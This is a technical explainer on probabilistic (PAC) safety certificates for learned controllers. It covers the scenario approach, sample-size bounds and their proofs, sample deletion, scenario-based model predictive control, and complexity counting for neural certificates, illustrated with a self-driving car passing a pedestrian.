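# When scenario-based PAC safety certificates hold for learned controllers

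## What a probabilistic safety certificate says and what it assumes

A probabilistic safety certificate gives an upper limit on how often a controller will do something unsafe in future. A controller is the rule that decides what a machine does next from what it has observed so far. To compute the limit, an engineer runs the controller many times, in a simulator or in the real world, and records what happens. The certificate also includes a second number, which bounds the probability that these records were misleading.

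Engineers turned to probabilistic certificates because the older method requires a proof from an exact mathematical model. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that for complex machines this model is often missing, too crude or too unwieldy to use. Sometimes the engineer cannot look inside the controller either. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) considers telecom operators who buy radio-network controllers from several vendors as sealed programs that take in observations and return actions. Almost the only option then is to run the controller and count how often it fails.

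*Probabilistic robustness analysis* (Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, 1997) gives the number of random samples needed to estimate, to a preset accuracy and confidence, the probability that an uncertain control system performs as required. The scenario approach, which dates from the mid-2000s, added guarantees for designs computed from the samples. Both are relevant to learned controllers.

### The closed loop and its rollouts

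Take a car that drives itself down a street and must get past a pedestrian, who may or may not step off the kerb. Ten times a second the controller, written π, receives the state x_t (the gap to the pedestrian, both speeds, the distance from the kerb) and returns an action u_t, say a braking force. Then the street does its part. The tyres grip well or badly, the pedestrian hesitates or hurries. These influences, which the controller does not choose, are the disturbance w_t. Together they produce the next state,

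x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t), with u_t = π(x_t),

and the next state goes back into the controller, which is why engineers speak of a closed loop. Nobody needs a formula for f. It is enough to be able to run it.

One complete run of H steps is a rollout. At ten decisions a second, H = 100 gives the car ten seconds to get by. Starting positions and disturbances vary, so rollouts vary too, and their probability law is the rollout distribution P_π. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, write it as a product, which in the notation used here reads

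P_π(x_0, …, x_H) = μ(x_0) · T(x_1 | x_0, π(x_0)) · … · T(x_H | x_{H−1}, π(x_{H−1})).

Here μ is the distribution of starting states and T(x′ | x, u) is the probability that action u in state x leads to x′. The street determines μ and T, but the controller π appears in every factor except the first. Two controllers on the same street therefore have different rollout distributions. A car that brakes late spends more time at short gaps than one that brakes early, and rollouts of the early-braking car give little information about what happens at those gaps.

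*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) treats a stochastic simulator as an elaborate random number generator, where each run yields one draw from P_π. The randomness can come from the transitions, the starting state, or simulator settings that the engineer is unsure about, such as friction.

### The chance constraint and its two probabilities

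Someone has to define what counts as unsafe, usually with a function g that takes a whole rollout and returns a number that is positive if the rollout was unsafe. For the car, g could be one metre minus the smallest gap during the run. The violation probability is then V(π) = P_π(g > 0), and the requirement V(π) ≤ ε is a chance constraint, an idea that Abraham Charnes and William Cooper brought into optimisation in 1959. It replaces the requirement that g ≤ 0 in every conceivable case, which is often impossible to meet. For example, no braking rule can keep the car a safe distance from every pedestrian who might sprint out from behind a van.

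What the certificate guarantees depends on how g defines failure. If g measures only safety, a car that stops when it first sees a pedestrian and never moves again has V = 0. GS and colleagues therefore count a run as a failure if it breaks the safety limit or leaves the task unfinished. In one of their simulated navigation tasks, a trained controller broke the safety limit in 2.0% of 10,000 runs, within the 5% they allow, but failed in 7.75% when runs that never reached the goal were also counted.

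Since P_π is unknown, so is V, and a finite batch of rollouts can flatter a bad controller. The guarantee therefore has two layers:

Pr[ V(π) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − β.

Guarantees of this form are called PAC, "probably approximately correct", after the learning theory that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. "Approximately" refers to ε, which accounts for randomness in future runs. If a fleet has a thousand such encounters a day, ε = 0.01 allows an average of ten unsafe ones. "Probably" refers to β, the chance that random sampling gives the engineer an unrepresentative batch of rollouts and leads them to certify a false bound.

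People often confuse β with ε, which usually makes the certificate look stronger than it is. A β of one in a billion with ε = 0.01 means only that the risk is almost certainly at most one percent. The value of ε also doesn't show which cases make up that one percent. Samari and colleagues concede that rare and possibly critical violations can still occur under any guarantee of this kind, and that ε would reach zero only with infinitely many samples.

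### The simplest certificate, worked in full

Suppose we freeze the controller's parameters, fix g and the number of runs N in advance, then run the controller N times independently, and no run fails.

If V were larger than ε, a single run would come out clean with probability below 1 − ε, and N independent runs would all come out clean with probability below (1 − ε)^N. So choose N to make that last number equal to β:

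(1 − ε)^N = β, which gives N = ln β / ln(1 − ε) ≈ (1/ε) · ln(1/β).

For ε = 0.01 and β = 10^-6, the formula gives 13.816 / 0.01005 = 1,374.6, so 1,375 clean runs are needed. Neither the dimension of the state nor the number of parameters in π appears in the proof, so a neural network with a million weights needs the same number of runs as a thermostat.

Raising confidence by tightening β takes far fewer extra runs than tightening ε. Tightening β from 10^-6 to 10^-12 doubles the required number of runs to 2,750, whereas tightening ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies it by ten, to 13,809.

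When k of the N runs fail, the certified ε rises to the largest failure probability at which the chance of k or fewer failures is still at least β. A single failure among the 1,375 runs raises ε from 0.0100 to about 0.0121. GS and colleagues tabulate how many runs are needed for a given target and number of failures. Certifying a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 306 with ten. They also suggest extending the test only while preliminary results look promising, but the guarantee assumes that N is fixed. If an engineer stops after 45 runs without a failure, and otherwise continues to 77 and accepts one failure, a controller with a 5% failure rate will pass about 14.5% of the time instead of 10%.

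β is the probability that an unsafe controller passes, which is how Vincent and colleagues word their own test. This differs from the probability that a controller that has passed is unsafe. If a workshop produces 990 controllers with a failure rate just over 5% for every 10 good ones, about 98 of the bad ones pass the 45-run test. Most of the workshop's certificates are then false, even though the test's guarantee holds.

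### When the samples also do the designing

So far we have used the samples only for a yes-or-no test of a claim fixed beforehand. Designers usually want to use them for more, such as determining how much clearance the car will keep, finding the speeds and gaps from which it can pass safely, or designing the controller itself.

In the simplest case, the certificate reports one number fitted to the data, the smallest clearance observed in N runs of the frozen controller. All N runs meet this bound by construction, so the absence of violations is not the evidence it would be for a bound fixed beforehand. With only one fitted number, however, the formula for a fixed bound still applies. If clearance varies continuously, the probability that more than a fraction ε of future runs fall below the reported clearance is exactly (1 − ε)^N.

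The same example shows what β adds. Conformal prediction takes a quantile of past errors as a bound on the next one. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that the method's guarantee contains only one probability. The method needs only exchangeable data, meaning data whose joint distribution stays the same under reordering. With 99 runs, the next run keeps at least the smallest observed gap with probability 99%. But that 99% is an average over all possible batches of 99 runs, and in about 37% of them (0.99^99), the smallest observed gap has a violation probability above 1%. The PAC statement with β = 10^-6 needs 1,375 runs because it limits the probability of such a batch to one in a million.

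Choosing among several controllers requires more test runs. Suppose an engineer has twenty candidates, all with a true failure rate of 5%, and gives each the 45-run test. Each passes with probability 9.9%, and at least one passes with probability 88%. An engineer who ships a controller that passed and quotes 90% confidence is badly mistaken. Vincent and colleagues insist on correcting for this and point out that earlier work on picking the least risky controller did not. The crudest correction divides β by the number of candidates, which here raises the test from 45 to 104 runs per controller.

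Dividing by twenty is possible. Dividing by infinity is not, and a designer who tunes a speed cap, a braking distance and a margin is choosing from a continuum. This calls for a scenario program. Write z for the three numbers and δ_i for the i-th scenario, one random sample:

minimise cost(z) subject to g(z, δ_i) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

The program is a substitute for imposing g(z, δ) ≤ 0 for every δ, which is impossible. If z changes how the car drives, δ_i must be the disturbance sequence (the pedestrian's walk and the road's grip), which a simulator can replay against any z. It cannot be a recorded rollout, because a rollout depends on the controller that was driving.

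Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, say the approach is attractive because it uses the same data for design and certification, without holding back a test set. The scenario theorem justifies this reuse by giving a guarantee that weakens as the solution's complexity grows, where complexity is the size of the smallest subset of samples that would have led to the same solution.

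Much of the literature uses scenario programs to compute a barrier certificate. This is a function B that gives every state a number. B is at most zero wherever a run can start and above zero wherever the state is unsafe, and the closed loop never carries a state from the first side to the second. A run that starts on the safe side therefore stays there, and nobody has to simulate it. For a car approaching a pedestrian who stands still, B can be the stopping distance plus two metres minus the gap:

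B = v²/(2a) + 2 − d.

At 14 metres per second, a car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared needs 14 metres to stop, so B reaches zero when the gap is 16 metres. A controller that brakes fully from that point holds B at zero until the car stops two metres short of the pedestrian. When disturbances are random, the usual condition is weaker. It requires that B not rise on average from one step to the next, which limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state but does not rule it out. Samari and colleagues add that failing to find a barrier does not prove the system either safe or unsafe.

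The no-crossing condition has to hold at infinitely many states, but a scenario program imposes it at only N sampled states and fits the coefficients of B to those. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a neural controller and a certificate by any available method, then refits some of the certificate's parameters with a scenario program. After the refit, the conditions may still fail in a small region. The stated bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely holds if the conditions are also true in that region.

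### What is different about a learned controller

An engineer who designs a braking rule chooses two or three numbers and can explain where each came from, whereas a learned controller gets its parameters from training on rollouts. GS and colleagues trained theirs on ten million interactions with a simulator. Their networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, which is small by current standards, but there are 4,096 weights between those two layers alone. Lindemann and colleagues attribute the fragility of learned components to a highly nonconvex training problem (one with many local solutions of uneven quality), differences between training and deployment, and poor robustness.

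None of this invalidates the 1,375-run certificate, provided that the controller stays frozen and the runs are new. Reusing the training rollouts as the certification sample is a problem because thousands of weights have already adapted to that data. Resuming training is also a problem because it produces a new controller with a new P_π, which the old certificate does not cover. Prashant and Easwaran index their controller by its training time for this reason. They build barrier certificates for the current controller, use them to find states that look doubtful, and train on those states.

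### The five premises

A certificate for a learned controller is only as good as five premises behind it.

1. **The complexity of the solution is counted correctly.** Whoever fits something to the samples has to pay for all of the fitting, including the nineteen candidates that went in the bin.

2. **The certified event is the one that matters.** The sampled barrier above limits the share of states at which a condition fails. A pedestrian cares about the share of runs that end in a collision, which can be a much larger number.

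3. **The samples are independent of each other and of the controller.** In a simulator the first half is a matter of discipline: GS and colleagues reset it before each run and draw the starting state and all noise afresh. The second half excludes any run that helped to train the controller, unless the theorem accounts for it. Recent theorems remain strict about this. The guarantee in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) requires two datasets, each of independent draws from one distribution and each independent of the other.

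4. **Deployment follows the sampled distribution.** Prashant and Easwaran call their version of this assumption trivial. Vincent and colleagues, who assume that the simulator reproduces the real dynamics exactly, admit that this never quite holds. The difference between the two distributions is known as distribution shift.

5. **Deploying the controller leaves that distribution unchanged.** A simulator may well include pedestrians who step back when a car comes fast. It is much less likely to include pedestrians who have learned, after a month of living with these cars, that they always yield, and who now cross without looking.

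## How a finite sample bounds the violation probability

The scenario theorem shows that a design fitted to N samples will probably also satisfy most new ones, as long as only a few of the N samples determined it. In a convex program, the number of adjustable variables limits how many samples can determine the design.

In the convex form of the scenario program, z is a vector of d real variables, the cost is linear in z, the N samples are independent, and the function g and any fixed limits on z are convex in z. Convexity means that if two designs satisfy a sampled constraint, every weighted average of them does too. The sample δ may enter g in any way. The violation probability V(z*) of the solution z* is random because z* depends on the samples drawn, and the task is to show that V(z*) exceeds ε with probability at most β.

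### One variable

Take a frozen controller and give each run a score s, for example the hardest braking during the run. The engineer wants the smallest number r that covers every sampled score:

minimise r subject to s_i ≤ r for i = 1, …, N.

The solution r* is the largest of the N scores, and its violation probability is the chance that a new run scores higher.

Let q be the smallest number that a new score exceeds with probability at most ε. Any r below q then has a violation probability above ε, and any r from q upwards does not. So V(r*) > ε happens exactly when all N scores lie below q. A single score lies below q with probability at most 1 − ε, since otherwise a number smaller than q would already have met the definition. The N scores are independent, so

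Pr[ V(r*) > ε ] ≤ (1 − ε)^N,

with equality if the scores vary continuously. This proves the formula given earlier for the smallest observed clearance.

### Leaving one sample out

In *Uncertain convex programs*, Calafiore and Campi (2005) extended this reasoning to programs with d variables. They call a sampled constraint a support constraint if removing it changes the solution. In the one-variable program, only the largest score gives a support constraint.

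We draw N + 1 samples, leave one out, solve the program with the other N, and check whether the solution violates the omitted sample. If it does, adding that sample back must change the solution, so the sample is a support constraint of the program with all N + 1 samples. When we repeat this for each sample, the number of violations cannot exceed the number of support constraints, which is at most d for a convex program with d variables.

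By symmetry, every sample has the same probability of being violated when it is the one left out. These N + 1 probabilities add up to at most d, so each is at most d/(N + 1). The left-out sample had no influence on the solution, so its probability of violation is the average of V(z*) over all batches of N samples:

E[ V(z*) ] ≤ d/(N + 1).

With one variable and 99 runs this gives 1%, the same figure that conformal prediction gives for the smallest gap in 99 runs.

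Convexity limits the number of support constraints to d. In the plane, the solution of a linear program is usually at a corner where two lines meet, and removing any other line doesn't change it. For general d, suppose that d + 1 constraints were all support constraints. Dropping the k-th gives a solution z_k with a lower objective value than z*, and z_k satisfies every constraint except the k-th. Each segment from z* to z_k contains a point whose objective value is slightly below that of z*, and this value can be the same for every k. By convexity, the point on the k-th segment satisfies every constraint except possibly the k-th.

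The d + 1 stopping points lie in a (d − 1)-dimensional hyperplane. Johann Radon proved in 1921 that any d + 1 points in such a hyperplane can be split into two groups whose sets of weighted averages overlap. A point in the overlap is a weighted average of the first group's points, which all satisfy the second group's constraints, and also of the second group's points, which all satisfy the first group's constraints. It therefore satisfies every constraint and has a lower objective value than z*, which is impossible because z* minimizes the objective under those constraints.

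### From the average to a confidence level

Markov's inequality turns a bound on E[V] into a PAC statement, since V exceeds ε with probability at most E[V]/ε. The resulting sample size is N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1, which is 499,999,999 samples for d = 5, ε = 0.01 and β = 10^-6.

A year later, Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, published a much better bound for the same programs. It limits the probability that V(z*) exceeds ε to

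C(N, d) · (1 − ε)^(N−d),

where C(N, d) is the number of ways to choose d items from N. Since this shrinks exponentially as N grows, 5,156 samples are enough in the same example.

In 2008, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, found the best bound possible for convex programs in general:

Pr[ V(z*) > ε ] ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i).

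The right-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For d = 1, it reduces to (1 − ε)^N. In the running example, the bound reduces the required number of samples to 2,334.

The bound is an equality for fully supported problems, in which the program has exactly d support constraints with probability one. Campi and Garatti illustrate this by finding the strip of smallest vertical height that contains 1,650 random points in the plane. The strip is defined by a slope, an offset and a half-width, so d = 3. The formula gives a probability of about 10^-5 that the strip misses more than 1% of the underlying distribution, and this is the actual probability, not only an upper bound. The 2006 formula gives an upper bound of 48.4, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

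The smallest disk around the same points also has three variables, but two points alone determine it when they lie at opposite ends of a diameter. Therefore, 10^-5 is only an upper limit for the disk.

### Why the sum appears

The proof for fully supported problems is short. Build a solution from just d samples, call its violation probability α, and let F be the distribution of α, which is still unknown. Now take m samples, where m is at least d. Exactly d of them are support constraints, and there are C(m, d) possibilities for which ones. A given group of d is the supporting group exactly when the other m − d samples all satisfy the solution built from that group. For a given α this has probability (1 − α)^(m−d). The possibilities are equally likely and exclude one another, so their probabilities must add up to one:

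C(m, d) · ∫ (1 − α)^(m−d) dF(α) = 1, for every m ≥ d.

The only distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 that satisfies all these equations is F(α) = α^d. Setting m = N and integrating from ε to 1 instead of from 0 to 1 gives the probability that the solution with N samples has a violation probability above ε. Repeated integration by parts turns that integral into the sum in the theorem.

When a problem has fewer than d support constraints, Campi and Garatti grow a ball around the solution until it touches enough further constraints. The ball violates at least as many constraints as its centre does, so a bound for the ball also covers the solution. Where constraints coincide, Campi and Garatti shift each one slightly at random and then let the shifts shrink to zero.

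For fully supported problems, V(z*) follows a Beta distribution with mean d/(N + 1), which agrees with the leave-one-out argument. For other problems, the theorem's bound can be far too conservative, especially when there are few support constraints compared with d (Berger and Jungers, 2025, *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*). Newer bounds therefore use the number of support constraints found after solving the problem.

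The sum does not depend on the distribution of the samples, so an engineer can apply it without knowing that distribution. It also does not depend on how severe a violation is. Calafiore and Campi give an example in which a variable must be at least 1,000,000 in one case out of a million and at least 0 in all the others. With 2,334 samples, the scenario program returns 0 about 99.8% of the time. That answer violates the constraint in only one case out of a million, well within ε = 0.01, but in that case it falls short by 1,000,000.

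### How many samples to draw

Solving the sum for N takes a computer. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a rule that needs only a calculator:

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d).

In the running example this is 200 × (13.82 + 5), or 3,764 samples after rounding up, 61% more than the sum requires. The table compares the two for several settings.

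| d | ε | β | N from the sum | N from the explicit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10^-6 | 1,375 | 2,964 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 10^-6 | 2,334 | 3,764 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 10^-6 | 3,260 | 4,764 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 10^-12 | 3,906 | 6,527 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 10^-6 | 23,422 | 37,632 |

As with the zero-failure test, N grows in proportion to 1/ε but only with the logarithm of 1/β. Campi and colleagues therefore recommend values of β such as 10^-10 or even 10^-20, small enough that the chance of an unlucky batch is negligible in practice. At ε = 0.01 and β = 10^-6, each additional variable adds roughly 200 samples, and fitting five variables takes 959 more samples than testing a design fixed in advance.

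In one of their examples, an engineer knows a machine's four coefficients only roughly and needs a compensator with two adjustable gains to cancel the noise acting on it. The program chooses the two gains and a bound on the output variance, which it minimises. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10^-10, the explicit rule requires 5,206 samples, each a complete set of coefficients, while the sum would require about 2,900. With 5,206 samples, the program returns two gains and a variance bound of 1.16, which holds for at least 99% of the possible machines, with confidence 1 − 10^-10.

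### Removing awkward samples

A single freak sample can spoil a design. If one simulated pedestrian sprints into the road at an improbable speed, the program may make the car crawl past everyone. Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, allow the engineer to look at all N samples, delete k of them and solve the program again. The resulting solution violates at most ε with confidence 1 − β if

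C(k + d − 1, k) · Σ_{i=0}^{k+d−1} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β.

The sum has k more terms than in the original theorem and is multiplied by a new factor. In the running example, allowing ten samples to be deleted raises N from 2,334 to about 5,070.

The engineer may use any rule to pick the k samples to delete, including a greedy search for the deletions that lower the objective value most, as long as the final solution violates every deleted sample. Software can check this condition and, if the final solution satisfies a deleted sample, delete others until the condition holds.

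Deriving the formula shows why the condition matters. Suppose the k samples to delete are chosen in advance. The remaining N − k determine the solution, and in the fully supported case its violation probability α has the Beta distribution found above. The k deleted samples had no influence on this solution, so it violates all of them with probability α^k. Multiplying the Beta density by α^k, integrating from ε to 1, and summing over all C(N, k) choices of deleted samples gives exactly the left-hand side of the formula. Without the condition, the factor α^k would drop out and the bound would be much weaker. Because the sum covers every choice, the engineer can use any deletion rule.

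Campi and Garatti test the effect of deleting points by fitting a strip that follows a cubic curve (d = 5) around 2,000 random points. With no deletions, the strip is 6.08 wide and its certified ε is 0.017. Deleting ten points narrows it to 4.32 and raises ε to 0.031. After 90 deletions, the width is 2.06 and ε is 0.097, about twice the 4.5% of sampled points that the strip misses. The first ten deletions narrow the strip by 29%, but the next ten after 80 narrow it by less than 4%.

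An engineer can look at all these strips before choosing one, but has to add up the candidates' β values. Here ten candidates at 10^-10 each give a total of 10^-9. Researchers have since applied the discarding bound to controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) reviews other work that gives conditions under which the tightest guarantees still hold after deletion.

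### A bound renewed at every step

In the examples so far, the engineer solves one program and keeps using the resulting design. Model predictive control instead solves a new program at every time step. The controller measures the current state, plans a sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out only the first action, and then plans again from the new state.

In *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues (2013) formulate each planning problem as a scenario program. At every step, the controller draws N disturbance sequences, each as long as the horizon, and searches for the action sequence that minimizes the objective while keeping all N predicted trajectories inside a convex safe region. The dynamics must be linear, but their coefficients may be random. Once the disturbances in a sequence are fixed, each predicted state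 is a constant plus a weighted sum of the planned actions, so the program is convex.

In their example, an action consists of two numbers and the horizon is five steps, so each program has ten variables. By the leave-one-out bound, keeping the expected violation at 10% would take 99 samples. But the controller carries out only the first action, and the safety constraint on the next state involves only the two numbers in that action, so at most two samples can be support constraints for that safety constraint. The expected violation at the next step is therefore at most 2/(N + 1), and 19 samples are enough to keep it at or below 10%.

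Over 10,000 simulated steps, the system was outside the safe region 9.87% of the time, almost exactly the permitted share. Earlier scenario-based controllers needed about 400 samples for this problem and left the region only about 0.05% of the time. They were much more cautious than the specification required, which raises the operating cost when the lowest-cost operation lies close to the limit. Deleting samples helps here too. When the controller drew 1,295 samples per step and deleted 100 of them, the average cost barely changed, but its standard deviation fell from 0.54 to 0.42.

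The guarantee holds even though successive states of a controlled system depend on one another, because the controller draws new samples at every step and the bound applies from whatever state the system has reached. Averaging the bound over the steps shows that the expected share of unsafe steps is at most ε over any period. In the long run, the actual share is also at most ε with probability one.

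The guarantee has no β because it concerns an average. Schildbach and colleagues have in mind applications such as a building whose rooms may occasionally get too warm, where the operator cares about the average. It would be a poor guarantee for the car and the pedestrian. The guarantee also requires the optimization program at every step to have a solution, so it doesn't cover a step where the controller finds no safe plan.

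### What the proof needs from the samples and the program

The leave-one-out argument relies only on symmetry among the samples, so exchangeable data are enough to show that the next sample violates the solution with probability at most d/(N + 1). The full theorem also needs independence, because its proof multiplies the probabilities of m − d separate events to get the factor (1 − α)^(m−d), which is wrong if the samples are dependent.

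Deployment must also follow the sampled distribution. Calafiore and Campi point out that the engineer uses this distribution both to draw samples and to measure the violation probability.

Support constraints are well defined only if the solution is unique. If several designs tie for the lowest objective value, a solver might switch between them when an irrelevant sample is removed, and that sample would then be wrongly counted as a support constraint. A fixed tie-break rule, such as always choosing the tied design with the smallest norm, prevents this.

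The number of active constraints, meaning those that the solution only just satisfies, is no substitute for the number of support constraints. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) notes that every support constraint in a convex program is active, but an active constraint need not be a support constraint. For example, two identical samples at the edge of the strip are both active, but removing either one does not change the solution because the other remains.

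The proof needs convexity to limit the number of support constraints to d. The problem must be convex in the design variables, but the system itself can be nonlinear. In *A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems*, Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues (2024) certify nonlinear systems, including neural networks that predict the next state. They restrict the barrier certificate to piecewise affine functions and bound the network above and below by linear functions. This gives a linear program in the barrier's coefficients, to which the theorem applies.

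Without convexity, a program can have more support constraints than its number of decision variables, d. Suppose a pedestrian uses a crossing during one of the next hundred seconds, each equally likely. The car must cross in the earliest second that no sampled pedestrian used, or in the 101st if none is free. The only decision variable is the car's crossing time, so d = 1. Each sample rules out one second but leaves the times before and after it open, so the permitted set is not convex. If six samples fall on seconds one to six, one in each, the car crosses in the seventh. Removing any one of them would let the car cross earlier, so all six are support constraints.

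The theorem's bound fails along with the limit on support constraints. With 1,375 samples, the probability that the car chooses a second with a 1% risk would be at most about one in a million under the bound. But the car makes such a choice whenever at least one of the hundred seconds has no sample, which has probability close to 100 × 0.99^1375, or about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the bound.

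Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, illustrate a similar case with a two-variable program in which all six constraints are support constraints. For programs with both continuous and integer variables, the proven upper bounds on the number of support constraints are very large.

Obstacles also make the problem nonconvex, because a path may pass on either side of one but not through it. Berger and Jungers plan a path through 100 waypoints in the plane using 20 sampled arrangements of the obstacles. Even if their program were convex, its 200 variables would outnumber the samples, so the sum in the theorem would equal one.

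The program that fits a neural network's weights is generally not convex, so the number of weights does not limit the number of support constraints. Even if it did, the 4,096 weights between the two hidden layers of a small controller would require about 440,000 samples at ε = 0.01 and β = 10^-6.

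## Counting complexity when the certificate is a neural network

The number of weights in a neural network can't replace d, the number of decision variables in a convex program, as a limit on complexity, because the same network may depend on a few of its training samples or on all of them. In *Data-driven certificate synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2026) train neural barrier certificates on recorded trajectories and note that non-convex problems generally offer no useful limit on the number of samples that matter before the data are observed.

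In a non-convex program, unlike a convex one, a constraint that is slack at the solution may still have affected it. The constraint may have ruled out a better solution elsewhere, or steered the training algorithm toward a different local minimum early on. Checking which constraints are tight at the end is therefore not enough to identify the samples that mattered.

### Complexity, and how to compute it

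We can avoid this difficulty by solving the problem first and then counting the complexity s, the size of the smallest subset of samples that yields the same solution as all N samples.

To find such a subset, an engineer can go through the samples one at a time, removing each and solving again. The engineer leaves the sample out if the solution stays the same and puts it back otherwise. After N solves, removing any remaining sample would change the solution. The subset may not be the smallest possible, but using it is conservative because a larger count only raises the certified ε.

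The count depends on whether removed samples are left out for good or put back before the next one is tested. In the earlier example, the car crosses in the first second that no sampled pedestrian used. With 1,375 samples spread over a hundred seconds, pedestrians almost certainly take every second, usually several times over, and the car crosses in the 101st. Removing any single sample changes nothing, because others fall in the same second. The program therefore has no support constraints, which would suggest that the data played no part in the design. Yet its complexity is 100, because a subset must contain a sample for each second to make the car wait that long.

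### Solve first, judge afterwards

Campi and Garatti introduced this procedure for convex programs in 2018 under the name "wait-and-judge". The engineer fixes a list of bounds ε(0), ε(1), …, ε(N) before drawing any data, then solves the program, counts s and reads off ε(s). Choosing the bound after seeing the data does not invalidate the guarantee, because β covers the whole list.

Campi, Garatti and Ramponi extended the idea to non-convex problems in the same year. For s below N, their bound is

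ε(s) = 1 − (β / (N · C(N, s)))^(1/(N−s)),

and ε(N) = 1. The proof takes a few lines. Pick any s of the N samples and compute the solution from those alone. If its violation probability is above ε(s), it satisfies the other N − s samples with probability below (1 − ε(s))^(N−s). But it must satisfy them all if it is to equal the solution of the full program, which satisfies every sample. There are C(N, s) ways to pick the group, so the chance that any group of size s reproduces the full solution and is also worse than ε(s) is at most

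C(N, s) · (1 − ε(s))^(N−s).

The formula sets this equal to β/N, and summing over the N possible values of s gives β. The argument doesn't use convexity or the number of variables.

The bound is loose because the proof does not account for how unlikely any particular group of samples is to determine the solution. Garatti and Campi obtained much sharper values in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization* (2022), at first under a condition called non-degeneracy, which requires that, with probability one, only one irreducible subset of the samples reproduces the solution. The crossing problem violates this condition because many samples coincide. Berger (2025) objects in *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making* that nobody can check non-degeneracy when the distribution is unknown.

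Wooding and colleagues state a version of the upper bound that does without non-degeneracy. It is easiest to describe with N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. Then ε(s) is the value above s/N for which

N · ε · Pr[exactly s heads] = β · Pr[more than s heads].

For N = 1,000 and β = 10^-6, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Complexity s | s/N | ε(s), 2018 formula | ε(s), current bound |
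|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.073 | 0.038 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.204 | 0.098 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.317 | 0.161 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.476 | 0.277 |

The current bound is about half the old one over much of this range and is close to the bound for a convex program. If the engineer knew in advance that the program was convex with ten variables, the certified ε would be 0.032, compared with 0.038 when a complexity of ten is counted afterwards.

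When non-degeneracy holds, the complexity count also gives a lower bound on the violation probability. For a design with s = 50, the violation probability is then between 0.020 and 0.099, with the same β of 10^-6 covering both bounds, so the count can also be used to reject a design as too risky for a 1% requirement.

The upper bound can be far above the actual violation probability, as in the crossing problem. A car that crosses in the 101st second has a violation probability of zero, but with 1,375 samples and s = 100, the 2018 formula gives a bound of 0.26 and the current one gives 0.12.

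The sharper theorems require stronger assumptions about the algorithm. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Manieri and colleagues, 2026) lists three. The order of the samples must not affect the solution. Adding samples that the current solution already satisfies must leave it unchanged, and adding a sample that it violates must change it. A program that minimises an objective function subject to all sampled constraints meets these conditions even if it is not convex, provided that a fixed rule breaks ties.

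Sometimes the engineer does know that the complexity can never exceed some d, whatever the data. Berger improves the bound for this case with an elementary argument. Look at only m of the N samples, including a given group of d. By symmetry, the chance that this group is the one that determines the solution for those m is 1/C(m, d). The other N − m samples must then all be satisfied, which for a bad solution has probability below (1 − ε)^(N−m). Multiplying by the number of groups gives

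C(N, d) · (1 − ε)^(N−m) / C(m, d),

and m can be whatever makes this smallest. For N = 1,000, d = 10 and β = 10^-6, the best m is about 275 and the certified ε is 0.036. The older compression bound, which amounts to setting m = d, gives 0.066. For a network no such d is available, so the engineer is left with the count made afterwards.

### Why ordinary training gives a vacuous bound

Suppose an engineer trains a network in the usual way, by gradient descent on the average loss over all N scenarios. Every scenario contributes to the gradients, so removing any one of them changes the final weights, even if only slightly. No smaller subset reproduces the network, so the complexity s equals N and the bound ε on the violation probability equals 1, which is true of any controller.

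Ordinary training violates the theorem's condition that samples the solution already satisfies must not change it, though the network itself may be perfectly safe. A scenario that the car handles comfortably still changes the weights slightly, and the theorem does not distinguish a slight change from a decisive one.

### Pick-to-Learn

Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti proposed a remedy in 2023. Their method, Pick-to-Learn, wraps a loop around any training algorithm so that most samples never touch the weights. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, extended it and applied it to controllers. Besides the data and the training algorithm, it needs a safety test for each sample, a score for how badly a sample fails, and an initial controller. The loop runs like this:

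1. Start with the initial controller and an empty training set T.
2. Test the current controller on every sample outside T.
3. If it passes on all of them, stop.
4. Otherwise, move the sample with the worst failure into T, retrain on T alone, and go back to step 2.

The complexity s is the size of T when the loop stops. For the car, each sample is a disturbance sequence, and its score could be how far the gap to the pedestrian falls below one metre. If the loop starts with 1,000 sequences and stops after moving ten into T, the current bound certifies ε = 0.038 with β = 10^-6. The other 990 sequences serve as a test, and the engineer did not have to choose them beforehand.

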